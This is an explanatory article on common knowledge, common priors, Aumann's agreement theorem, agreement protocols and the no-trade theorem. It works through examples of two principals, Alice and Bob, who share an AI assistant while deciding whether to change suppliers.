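# What changes for an AI that serves several people when they lack common knowledge

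## What are common knowledge and a common prior?

A multi-principal AI acts for two or more people or organisations at once, and these are called its principals. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People have a common prior when all their beliefs follow from one probability distribution, so any differences in their beliefs come from differences in what they have learned. Both ideas come from philosophy and game theory, and much of what theorists can guarantee to the principals of a multi-principal AI depends on them.

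Suppose Alice and Bob run a small firm and share an AI assistant that handles the firm's orders. Alice has heard from a friend that their main supplier is short of money. Bob has seen the supplier's order book, which looks healthy. Neither has told the other. Before they let the assistant decide whether to change suppliers, they would probably want three guarantees: that no other action would suit both of them better than the one it takes, that neither of them will lose by telling it the truth, and that if they disagree about how likely the supplier is to fail, talking it over, perhaps through the assistant, will end in agreement. Theorists have proved results of all three kinds, some of them fifty years ago. Nearly all the proofs assume a common prior, common knowledge of something (such as each other's beliefs or the rules of the procedure), or both, and Alice and Bob may have neither.

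### States, information and probabilities

The standard model begins with a set of states. A state is a complete description of one way the world might be, including what each person has learned, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "the supplier fails this year" is the set of all states in which it does.

An information partition represents a person's private information by dividing the states into groups called cells. The person can tell which cell the true state is in but cannot tell apart the states inside that cell. In their survey *Agreeing to Disagree*, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) imagine two scientists who face seven possible laws of nature and run different experiments. A scientist's result may rule out some of the laws without identifying the true one, and the laws that remain form a cell.

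Someone knows an event if the event contains every state in the cell she is in. This notion of knowledge is demanding because it implies that whatever a person knows is true, and that she knows both what she knows and what she does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) lists all the axioms and notes that people satisfy them exactly when their information forms a partition. The axiom that people know what they do not know is the least realistic, because someone who has never thought of a possibility does not know that she is ignorant of it.

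A prior is a person's probabilities before she learns her private information, and a posterior is her probabilities afterwards. She gets her posterior by conditioning on her cell, which means she drops every state outside it and scales up the probabilities of the remaining states proportionally until they sum to 1.

An example with nine states, numbered 1 to 9, illustrates these ideas. Alice and Bob both give each state a prior probability of 1/9. The event "the supplier fails" is {3,4}. The true state is 1, so the supplier survives.

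| Person | Cell | Posterior probability of {3,4} |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | {1,2,3} | 1/3 |
| Alice | {4,5,6} | 1/3 |
| Alice | {7,8,9} | 0 |
| Bob | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| Bob | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| Bob | {9} | 0 |

In state 1, Alice is in the cell {1,2,3}. One of these three states belongs to the event, so her posterior is 1/3. Bob is in {1,2,3,4}, where two of the four states belong to the event, so his posterior is 1/2. Their shared prior was 2/9, or about 22%. The event is false in state 1, so learning something true has made both of them more confident of something false. This can happen with other numbers too. One of Bonanno and Nehring's scientists can go from 75% to 86% confidence in a false proposition after a sound experiment.

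### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Alice knows Bob's posterior because she considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible, and in all of them Bob's cell is {1,2,3,4} and his posterior is 1/2. Bob knows Alice's posterior too, though not which cell she is in. He considers states 1, 2, 3 and 4 possible. Her cell is {1,2,3} in the first three states and {4,5,6} in state 4, but her posterior is 1/3 in either cell. The two posteriors are therefore mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows them but may not know that the others do.

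Alice knows that Bob's posterior is 1/2, but one level further up, Bob does not know that she knows this. He cannot rule out state 4, in which Alice would know only that the state is in {4,5,6}. She would then consider state 5 possible, and in state 5 Bob's posterior is 0.

Common knowledge requires every such level to hold. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, spells out the chain for two people: both know the event, 1 knows that 2 knows it, 2 knows that 1 knows it, 1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows it, and so on. Because nobody can check infinitely many levels one at a time, Aumann supplied a test that takes finitely many steps when there are finitely many states. The test uses a common coarsening of Alice's and Bob's partitions, which groups the states into cells that each consist of whole cells of Alice's and also of whole cells of Bob's. The common coarsening that merges as little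 as possible is called the finest common coarsening (economists also call it the meet). An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the whole cell of the finest common coarsening that includes that state.

In the nine-state example, merging overlapping cells puts all nine states into a single cell. Alice's cell {1,2,3} overlaps Bob's {1,2,3,4}, which adds state 4. State 4 adds the rest of Alice's {4,5,6}, states 5 and 6 add the rest of Bob's {5,6,7,8}, and states 7 and 8 add the rest of Alice's {7,8,9}. The only event that is common knowledge is therefore the trivial one that some state from 1 to 9 is true. "Bob's posterior is 1/2" is the event {1,2,3,4}, and "Alice's posterior is 1/3" is the event {1,2,3,4,5,6}. Neither contains all nine states, so neither is common knowledge.

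This test and the infinite chain pick out the same events. A cell of the finest common coarsening consists of whole cells for each person, so whenever the true state is in it, everyone knows that it is. Everyone therefore knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. For the other direction, each merger corresponds to what somebody considers possible. In state 1, Bob considers 4 possible; in 4, Alice would consider 5 possible; in 5, Bob would consider 8 possible; in 8, Alice would consider 9 possible. If a sequence like this leads to a state outside the event, then some statement of the form "Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows…" is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the full proof.

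In the same paper Aumann proved the agreement theorem: if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Alice's 1/3 and Bob's 1/2 can differ only because the two numbers are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge.

The idea is older than Aumann's definition. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of it in the book *Convention* (1969), and the sociologist Morris Friedell had worked out a mathematical version in a report of 1967. Lewis wanted to explain how people with finite minds could have common knowledge at all, and the answer was that they need some public event to base it on. Suppose that every student in a class has heard privately that the lecturer will be late, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each may think that nobody else has heard. When one of them says it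 aloud, everyone hears it, everyone can see that everyone has heard it, and the whole chain follows. Lewis also required that people know they share the same standards of reasoning and the same background information. Without that, an announcement in front of everyone can still leave each listener unsure what the others made of it. (Lewis later regretted the name, since what people share in this way need not be knowledge, or even true.)

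### Three different things that can go wrong

People can lack a common prior even when none of them has private information and their estimates are common knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob read the same public report on the supplier together, then tell each other how likely they think it is to fail. Alice says 60% and Bob says 20%, because they began with different views of how often such firms collapse.

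People can also have private information when they share a prior and their posteriors are common knowledge. A review on the forum LessWrong of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, gives an example. Two people with a common prior each roll a fair die out of the other's sight and ask whether the two numbers match. Whatever they rolled, both put the probability of a match at 1/6, and these equal posteriors are common knowledge. Yet if they told each other their numbers, they would know whether the numbers match.

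The third failure is that people don't know what the others know. The assistant sends Alice and Bob the same report in separate messages, and neither can tell whether the other received it. They have the same prior, the same evidence about the supplier and the same posterior, but the contents of the report are not common knowledge. Neither has private information about the supplier, which is what they have to decide about. Each does privately know that their own message arrived. Some private information like this is necessary for the failure, because in the partition model two people with identical partitions have common knowledge of everything they know.

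These problems are easy to confuse, partly because their symptoms overlap. Equal posteriors, for instance, are not evidence of common knowledge. In another example from the review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin is equally likely to have a 90% bias to heads or a 90% bias to tails. Two people each see one of two flips, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads, but neither knows what the other saw. The problems also have different remedies. Pooling evidence solves the problem in the dice example, but it doesn't help two people who read the same report and started from different priors. Announcing posteriors doesn't help the dice players, because they already know them. Alice and Bob in the nine-state example have a common prior, but they have private information and lack knowledge of what the other knows.

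### Types

The infinite chain also appears in the economist John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which considers two competing firms that do not know each other's costs or finances. What the first firm should charge depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it expects the second firm to believe about the first firm's costs, on what it expects the second firm to believe about that expectation, and so on. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with such situations.

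Harsanyi handled the regress by combining everything private about a player (resources, preferences, and beliefs about the others) into the player's type. In his model, a lottery draws a type for each player at the start. Players see only their own type, but they all know the lottery's probabilities. A player's type determines what they believe about the other player's type, and a player of that type has beliefs too, so every level of beliefs about beliefs can be calculated from one table of probabilities.

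For Alice and Bob, the types are simply their cells, and the lottery looks like this:

| | Bob {1,2,3,4} | Bob {5,6,7,8} | Bob {9} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice {1,2,3}** | 3/9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice {4,5,6}** | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0 |
| **Alice {7,8,9}** | 0 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

In state 1 Alice is certain of Bob's type, but Bob isn't certain that she knows it. He gives probability 3/4 to her actual type and 1/4 to the type {4,5,6}, and an Alice of type {4,5,6} would give only 1/3 to Bob's actual type.

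Almost all later work on incentives uses the device because it is so convenient. It brings in both of the strong assumptions at once, because the lottery's probabilities are a common prior and everyone knows them. In Part III of the same work, Harsanyi calls a game consistent if the players' beliefs can all come from one such distribution and inconsistent if they cannot, and recommends a consistent model unless there is some special reason against it. The usual defence of a common prior is that people with the same information have no reason to hold different beliefs, so any difference in beliefs must come from a difference in information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument seems to restate the assumption more than support it.

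Partitions need a similar assumption. To work out what Bob knows about Alice's knowledge, one has to assume that he knows how her information divides the states. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, point out that a bare description, such as "Alice knows the supplier is in trouble and Bob does not", fits more than one model. In one model Alice knows that Bob does not know, and in another she is unsure whether he does. Aumann answered that a truly complete description of a state already includes everyone's information, so describing the states also specifies the partitions. Dekel and Gul accept that this is appealing but object that it does not show how to build such a model for people who start without one.

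### Before, between and after

A shared AI's policy is a rule that fixes what it will do in each situation it may meet. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Whether a policy is better for a principal depends on when it is judged. At the ex ante stage, before anyone has private information, each principal judges a policy by their prior. At the interim stage, each principal has only their own information and judges by their posterior. At the ex post stage, all the information has been revealed.

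The three standpoints can give different answers about the same change. Suppose a new policy leaves Bob exactly as well off as before in every state. It gives Alice 1 unit more in every state except 2 and 3, where she loses 2. Ex ante, she expects to gain 1/3 on average, because she gains 1 in seven states and loses 2 in the other two. If she then learns that the true state is in {1,2,3}, her expected change becomes (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1, so she would refuse the policy at the interim stage. But the true state is 1, so ex post she would have gained 1. An assistant that promises its principals that no better policy exists must therefore specify whether it is comparing policies ex ante, at the interim stage or ex post.

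The ex ante comparison requires a time before anyone had private information, and there may not have been one. Dekel and Gul describe a case where there was. Two firms may each take one soil sample from a tract of land that might hold oil, and published experiments have already told both firms the odds, so they share a prior before they sample. When people arrive with their beliefs already formed, a theorist can still model what they believe about each other, but the model does not produce a prior. Dekel and Gul conclude that ex ante efficiency and the common prior assumption are not sensible notions in that setting. If Alice and Bob wrote their assistant's instructions before either had heard anything about the supplier, their situation is close to that of the oil firms. But if they brought the assistant a disagreement that was already years old, the question of what they would both have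 accepted beforehand may have no answer.

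## Why can people with the same prior not agree to disagree?

By Aumann's agreement theorem, two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. This holds even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

The proof has four steps. Let P be the common prior, E the event, and M the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for E is a and that Bob's is b.

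1. Because Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it equals a in every state in M.
2. M consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, which do not overlap. In each such cell C her posterior is P(E and C)/P(C), so P(E and C) = a × P(C).
3. Adding up these equations for all her cells in M gives P(E and M) = a × P(M). So a is the prior probability of E given M.
4. By the same argument, b is the prior probability of E given M. Alice and Bob both use P, so a = b.

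The argument uses common knowledge of the posteriors in step 1 and the common prior in step 4. If Alice and Bob had different priors, the first three steps would still work for each of them separately. But a would then be Alice's prior probability of E given M and b would be Bob's, and the two need not be equal.

Without common knowledge, a person's posterior can vary from state to state within M. In the nine-state example M contains all nine states. Alice's posterior is 1/3 in six of them and 0 in three, which averages to 2/9. Bob's is 1/2 in four and 0 in five, which also averages to 2/9. With a common prior these averages always match, but only common knowledge forces each person's actual posterior to equal the average. (Near misses do limited damage. If the posteriors are only common p-belief, meaning that everyone gives them probability at least p, gives probability at least p to everyone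 doing so, and so on, they can differ, but by less and less as p approaches 1.)

### Talking until they agree

Alice and Bob can create the missing common knowledge by taking turns announcing their posteriors, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. Suppose the true state is 1 and Alice goes first.

She announces 1/3. Bob expected this number in all four of the states he considers possible, so he learns nothing about the supplier from it. But it is now public that the state is not 7, 8 or 9, where she would have announced 0. Bob announces 1/2, which Alice expected too, and this publicly rules out 5 and 6, where he would have announced 0.

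In state 4, Alice would have started with the cell {4,5,6}, and Bob's message would have ruled out 5 and 6, so she would be certain that the supplier will fail. Instead she announces 1/3 again, and this time Bob learns something, because her announcement rules out state 4. He is left with {1,2,3} and announces 1/3. The sequence is therefore 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, and the agreement is common knowledge.

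They would also have reached 1/3 by pooling their evidence, since {1,2,3} is all that their two cells have in common.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) explains why such a conversation has to end when there are finitely many states. As long as the two posteriors differ, someone's announcement must eventually split a cell of the other person's partition. Cells never merge again because neither person forgets anything, and a finite set can be split only finitely many times. But agreement can take a long time. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree.

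### How long does it take?

People rarely need exact agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob only need their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however much either of them knows. They need at most 64 messages to come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to come within 0.1 with probability 0.9.

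The proof tracks the square of a person's estimate, averaged over all states according to the prior. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and updates, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. If the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, the average square rises by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square cannot exceed 1, and at most 1/(δε²) such increases can occur. In the nine-state example, the average square is 2/27 for Alice at the start, 3/27 for Bob after her first message, and 4/27 for Alice after his reply. It is still 4/27 for Bob after her second message, when their estimates are equal in every state.

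An exact probability might take infinitely many digits to write down, so Aaronson also considered two-bit messages. An imaginary onlooker shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information. Each speaker reports only whether their estimate is well above the onlooker's, well below it, or close to it. The number of messages needed is still of order 1/(δε²). For N people who can talk only to their neighbours in a network, it is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links separating any two of them.

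These probabilities all come from the common prior, so Aaronson proved only that Alice and Bob should both *expect* to agree soon. If their shared prior fits the world badly, the true state may be one of those they thought unlikely, in which the conversation takes a long time.

Needing only a few messages doesn't help much if Alice and Bob can't work out what to send. If the relevant facts take n bits to write down, there can be 2ⁿ states or more, too many to check one by one. Aaronson assumed that Alice and Bob can calculate the quantity they care about in any given state, and can draw random states from those that either of them would consider possible. They can then imitate ideal Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who saw their evidence and the whole transcript, could hardly tell the difference. They have to add a little random noise to their messages, because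 otherwise a tiny error in an estimate near a threshold could change what they send.

Surprisingly, the amount of computation does not depend on n. But it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 when ε and δ are both 1/4, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical. Drawing states that the other person would consider possible is also demanding, because Alice must know how Bob's information divides the states.

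Conversations like these look odd compared with real ones. An onlooker who has heard only Alice's opening 1/3 should expect Bob's reply to average 1/3, because six states remain and he would announce 1/2 in four of them and 0 in two. In a real argument, by contrast, someone who hears 5% and answers 90% expects the other person to move to 10% or 15% at best. Aaronson says that Alice herself should also expect Bob's reply to average her own number, but this is too strong, because in state 1 she announces 1/3 knowing that he will answer 1/2.

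### Agreement on the wrong number

The two dice players agreed on 1/6 although their combined evidence would have settled the question. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus. In a simpler case, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree from the start and learn nothing by exchanging posteriors.

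Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in one sense, because with probability 1 a single step of their exchange takes people to the posterior they would have reached by pooling their evidence. For example, if both coins instead landed heads 51% of the time, Alice would announce 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, and Bob could work out her coin from the number. But people who round their numbers can still fail to pool their evidence. If Alice rounded her figure to "about a half", Bob would learn nothing. With Aaronson's two-bit messages and ε = 0.1, she would report "close to the onlooker" whatever she had seen.

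More useful results show when agreement can be trusted. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that false consensus cannot happen when people's private information is independent given the outcome. In the supplier case, this would mean that someone who already knew whether the supplier fails could learn nothing more about what Bob saw in the order book from the rumour Alice heard. The coins don't meet this condition, because anyone who knows that they match can infer one from the other.

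Kong and Schoenebeck measure the value of a person's private information by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, given everything said so far. Under their condition, everyone's information together is worth at most the sum of the separate values. When n people nearly agree, each person's remaining information is worth at most a small amount ε, so pooling all of it would reduce uncertainty by at most nε.

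Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, independently reached a similar result with a condition they call rectangle substitutes. Alice's evidence must improve an estimate no more for someone who already has Bob's evidence than for someone who does not. This must remain true however a conversation might narrow down what the two of them have seen. The coins are far from meeting this condition, because Alice's coin does not improve the estimate on its own but removes an expected squared error of 1/4 for someone who has seen Bob's. When the condition holds, people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence, however little they have told each other.

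*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives a different protocol that works under assumptions strictly weaker than this condition. But nobody can tell from the agreement alone whether any of these conditions holds, so Alice and Bob would do better to exchange their evidence as well as their estimates where they can.

### From beliefs to decisions

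Alice and Bob may care more about what to do than about a probability. Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently extended the theorem to actions. Their result concerns a rule that assigns to each set of states the action a person should take when all they know is that the true state is in that set. The rule must satisfy a sure-thing condition, which says that if it assigns the same action to two sets that do not overlap, it also assigns that action to the two combined. If people follow the same such rule and their actions are common knowledge, they take the same action.

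The proof is Aumann's with one step changed. Alice takes the same action in each of her cells in M, so by the sure-thing condition the rule assigns that action to M as a whole. The same is true of Bob, and since they follow the same rule, their actions must match. Conditioning on a common prior is a special case in which the "action" is a posterior. For most practical choices, though, people follow the same rule only if they share a prior and want the same things.

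People can also reach agreement by announcing actions instead of probabilities. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that people who reveal only the action they prefer reach approximate agreement with probability 1 − δ within order 1/(εδ) rounds, no matter how many quantities their beliefs cover.

The sure-thing condition is a stronger assumption than it looks. The philosopher Harvey Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, describes a businessman who would bet on an election if he knew who would win, whoever it was, but who should not bet without knowing. Similarly, suppose that exactly one of two new suppliers is reliable, and that it is common knowledge that Alice has found out which and Bob has not. It is then common knowledge that Alice would switch and Bob would stay with the current supplier, although they have the same prior and the same goals. The puzzle goes away if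 "switch to the first" and "switch to the second" count as different actions, because it is then no longer common knowledge what Alice would do.

Moses and Nachum (1990) found a deeper problem. The proof relies on what the rule assigns to M, but Alice can never know only that the state is in M. In the nine-state example, the model assumes she always knows which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the state. If she knew only that the state was somewhere from 1 to 9, she would not know which group it was in. The proof therefore depends on what she would do in a situation the model rules out. Aumann's original theorem avoids this problem more easily, because the prior gives E a probability given M whether or not anyone could ever have exactly that information.

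Lederman replies that the rule can describe what anybody with a given body of evidence ought to believe, whether or not Alice in particular could have that evidence. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, accept that the original reasoning had a flaw and reformulate the principle to avoid it. Tarbush (2011), in *Agreeing to disagree with generalised decision functions*, also repairs it, but the repair requires that people's decisions not depend on their information about one another. This requirement is reasonable for deciding whether the supplier is sound. It would exclude a choice like whether Alice should place an order herself, if the answer depends on whether Bob knows that one is needed.

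### Do they know that the other reasons correctly?

People disagree in public all the time, and many of them carry on after long discussion. Some theorists infer that they must have different priors. Aaronson began by suspecting that real conversations were too long or too hard to compute. Having found that neither was the main obstacle, he concluded that the common prior is a poor idealisation for studying disagreement. (Some newer protocols for people and AI systems do without it.)

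Lederman argues that the inference is invalid because, besides a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors, Aumann's proof also needs common knowledge that everyone updates by conditioning. Step 2 relies on this when it assumes that Alice's posterior is the correct one in *every* cell in M, including cells she is not in.

Lederman's example has six equally likely states and two people, Arnheim and Diotima. The event is {1,6} and the true state is 1. Arnheim's cells are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, so his posterior is 1/3 in every state. Diotima's cells are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. In the first, her posterior is 1/2, which is correct. In the second, the correct posterior is 1/4, but she would mistakenly arrive at 1/2 there too. It is therefore common knowledge that his posterior is 1/3 and hers is 1/2. They agree to disagree even though they have the same prior, know which prior it is, and have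 both updated correctly in the true state.

Other hidden assumptions matter too. Lederman constructs a case in which two people have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is. Their posteriors, 2/3 and 1/2, are common knowledge, yet they differ. In another case, a woman looks at a rectangle from too far away to distinguish similar sizes, so her information does not form a partition, and this leads to a public disagreement between 1/2 and 5/8.

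People with the same prior can even agree to disagree just because one of them thinks the other might be mistaken. Suppose Alice is certain that the supplier will survive, and would be just as certain if it were about to fail, while Bob thinks either outcome is possible. If the supplier does survive, neither of them believes anything false. Their different probabilities can still be common belief, which is like common knowledge except that the beliefs don't have to be true.

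Aumann's mathematics is still correct, since his model makes these assumptions true in every state. Lederman notes that Aumann acknowledged in 1998 that the theorem requires common knowledge of Bayesian updating. The correction applies to the short version that people usually quote. It means that an assistant that watches Alice and Bob disagree for months cannot conclude that they started from different priors, because each may just be unsure how well the other reasons.

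Aumann's proof limits how much this can explain, however. If everything else in his model holds and only Diotima ever updates wrongly, the gap between the two posteriors equals the sum of her errors, each weighted by the prior probability, given M, of the cell where she makes it. In Lederman's example she errs by 1/4 in a cell with probability 4/6, and 4/6 × 1/4 = 1/6, which is the difference between 1/2 and 1/3. Arnheim gives probability 1/3 to state 3, where she would be wrong, so he has serious doubts about her from the start.

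A small chance of error can therefore produce only a small public disagreement. If Alice says 60%, Bob says 20%, and both numbers are common knowledge, then given the evidence they share, their individual chances of having updated wrongly must add up to at least 40%. If mistakes are rarer than that, some other assumption has failed, and the common prior is an obvious candidate.

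## When do differences in belief justify a bet?

When Alice and Bob give an event different probabilities, there is always a bet on it that both expect to profit from. In state 1 of the nine-state example, Alice thinks the supplier has a 1/3 chance of failing and Bob thinks it has a 1/2 chance. Suppose Alice pays Bob $7 if it fails and Bob pays Alice $5 if it survives. Alice expects to gain 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 7 = $1, and Bob expects to gain 1/2 × 7 − 1/2 × 5 = $1. Each can also predict that the other will want the bet.

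The bet does not go ahead once Alice and Bob consider the states in which both would accept it. Bob would refuse it in states 5 to 9, where he knows that the supplier will survive. So if Alice were in the cell {4,5,6}, she would know that he accepts only in state 4, where the supplier fails and she pays $7, and she would refuse too. The bet could then go ahead only in states 1, 2 and 3. Bob, in the cell {1,2,3,4}, can work this out. The chance of failure in those three states is 1/3, so he expects to lose $1 and turns the bet down.

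One step of reasoning is not enough to reach that conclusion. In state 1, Alice expected Bob to accept whatever the true state was, so she learns nothing from his acceptance, and he likewise learns nothing from hers. Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) gives a similar example with five possible signals and an even bet of one dollar. When the third signal occurs, both people think they have a 2/3 chance of winning. They accept if they ignore each other's reasoning, and they still accept if they consider only what the other's acceptance reveals. If they follow the reasoning to the end, they find that the bet would go ahead only after the third signal, when the odds are even. Any dislike of risk is then enough to make them decline.

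Alice and Bob could also rule out the bet by discussing it. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) proved in *Don't Bet on It* that if two people share a prior and their information partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In the supplier case, the discussion runs much like their exchange of posteriors. Bob's first yes publicly rules out states 5 to 9, Alice's next yes rules out state 4, and Bob then withdraws.

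### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers trades of every kind, including bets. They divide a state into facts that affect what people own or want, such as whether the supplier fails, and signals that matter only as evidence about those facts, such as the rumour and the order book. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Nobody likes risk for its own sake. People may be risk-neutral, which means they care only about their average gain, or risk-averse.
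2. Before the signals arrive, the existing arrangement is Pareto optimal: no trade whose terms depend on the facts would help one person without hurting another.
3. Everyone agrees on how likely each signal is, given the facts. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant.
4. After the signals arrive, it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as much as no trade.

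Under these conditions, everyone is indifferent between the trade and no trade. If they are all strictly risk-averse, no actual trade meets the conditions.

The proof follows Aumann's. Suppose that condition 4 holds and somebody strictly prefers the trade. Let M again be the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Because the trade's acceptability is common knowledge, each person likes it in each of their own cells inside M, and therefore on average over M. So before the signals arrived, they would all have welcomed a contract to trade if the state turned out to be in M and do nothing otherwise.

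This would contradict condition 2 if the contract depended only on the facts, but it also depends on signals. Milgrom and Stokey therefore replace each payment with its average given the facts. Since people agree on how likely the signals are given the facts, they all calculate the same averages, and the payments still balance. Nobody who is risk-neutral or risk-averse objects to receiving the average instead of the gamble. The new trade depends only on the facts and would have made someone better off from the start without making anyone worse off, which condition 2 rules out.

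The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. If people have already taken every opportunity to insure each other, their only remaining reason to trade is the hope that the bet favours them, and the other side's willingness to trade is evidence that it doesn't.

A common prior guarantees condition 3 but isn't required for it. Alice and Bob could start with priors of 60% and 20%, as long as they agreed on, for example, how much more common healthy order books are among firms that survive than among firms that fail. Their different priors would give them a reason to bet before either learned anything, but condition 2 means that they have already made every such bet they wanted. The theorem rules out *further* betting prompted by new private information.

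People can still learn from the market even though nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey showed that if a market reopens after the signals arrive, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in relative prices reveals everyone's combined evidence. Under their assumptions, even the smallest trader cannot profit from private information at the old prices, because trying to do so moves the prices.

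Morris (2009) notes in the lecture *Trade and Information* that any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" can leave room for a bet. Common p-belief with p close to 1 is a better substitute for common knowledge because, with some qualifications, it rules out all but small expected gains. Without common knowledge or such common p-belief, people with the same prior may well bet because of their private evidence.

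### A bet between 0.9 and 0.1

Now suppose that Alice and Bob have read the same report on the supplier and neither has any private information. Alice thinks the probability that the supplier will fail is 0.9, Bob thinks it is 0.1, and both of these estimates are common knowledge between them. Bob sells Alice a ticket for $50 that pays her $100 if the supplier fails.

| | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
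|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier fails | 0.9 | 0.1 | +$50 | −$50 |
| Supplier survives | 0.1 | 0.9 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Expected gain | | | +$40 | +$40 |

Any price between $10 and $90 would suit them both. Bob's offer doesn't put Alice off, because she already knows that he thinks the supplier is sound and that he has seen nothing she hasn't. The reasoning that ruled out the earlier bet therefore doesn't apply here.

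Together, they expect to gain $80 from a bet that only moves money between them. No single probability of failure would give both of them an expected gain. If failures happen 90% of the time in cases like this, Bob loses $40 on average.

An outsider can take advantage of this. Suppose the outsider buys the ticket from Bob for $20 and sells the same promise to Alice for $80. Alice and Bob each expect to gain $10. The outsider keeps $60 whatever happens, so Alice and Bob together lose $60. Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, proved that whenever there is a bet that everyone expects to win, an outsider can offer each person a deal they like and be sure of a profit.

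Different priors justify the bet in that each person acts sensibly on their own beliefs. It is less clear whether this is a good enough reason for a shared assistant to arrange the bet, particularly since risk-neutral people would keep raising the stakes until at least one of them had staked everything.

People can also have different priors when they give the same estimate. In one of Morris's examples, Alice and Bob agree that two outcomes are equally likely. Alice is about to see a signal that she thinks has a 3/4 chance of being correct, while Bob thinks the chance is 2/3. She will then predict the outcome, and Bob will pay her $24 if she is right, while she will pay him $60 if she is wrong. She expects to gain 3/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 60 = $3, and Bob expects to gain 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 24 = $4. They disagree only about how accurate the signal is, but that is enough to make their beliefs not concordant,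 so the no-trade theorem does not apply.

### How to tell whether there is a common prior

Economists call a bet agreeable if the payments add up to zero in every state and each person, in every state, expects to gain given what they know there. If people share a common prior, no bet is agreeable. Each person's average gain over all the states, under that prior, would have to be positive, but the payments add up to zero in every state, so the average gains must also add up to zero.

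Conversely, if there are finitely many states and no agreeable bet, a common prior exists. Morris proved this in 1994, and Yossi Feinberg published an extension to some infinite models in 2000. Samet's *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998) gives a proof in only a few lines.

Samet starts from posteriors and asks which priors could have produced them. In the nine-state example, Alice's posteriors treat the states in each of her cells as equally likely, so they fit any prior that is equal across states 1 to 3, equal across states 4 to 6, and equal across states 7 to 9. The three groups can have any weights, because her posteriors don't depend on how likely she was to end up in each cell. Bob's posteriors fit any prior that is equal across states 1 to 4 and equal across states 5 to 8. The only prior that fits both gives every state 1/9.

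Each person's possible priors form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. If Alice's set and Bob's set have a point in common, that point is a common prior. If they don't, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat surface can separate them. This surface gives a list of numbers, one for each state, whose average is positive under every one of Alice's possible priors and negative under every one of Bob's. If Bob pays Alice these amounts (and she pays him where they are negative), they have an agreeable bet. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, each set is a single point, and the numbers +50 and −50 average +40 under Alice's prior and −40 under Bob's.

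Samet extended the argument to any number of people. But as Lehrer and Samet explain, the equivalence can fail when the list of states is infinite, because there may be neither an agreeable bet nor a common prior. Even in finite models, the common prior might give probability 0 to all of M, and then it doesn't limit the bets people would make in the true state.

The size of the bets also indicates how far apart the priors are. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman defines a distance d between 0 and 1 for a group's priors and proves that the members cannot have common knowledge that each of them expects to gain more than d times the largest payment. Alice and Bob each expect to gain $40 from a bet whose largest payment is $50, so the distance between their priors must be at least 0.8.

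Testing for a common prior requires everybody's posteriors in every state, including states that did not occur. Asking Alice and Bob what they think now, and what they think the other thinks, will not show whether they share a prior. Morris notes that a common prior has no implications for any finite number of levels of belief. As long as people agree about which states are possible, a model with a common prior can match everything they believe about each other up to the thousandth level. A gap between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 could therefore come from private information, unless the two numbers are common knowledge.

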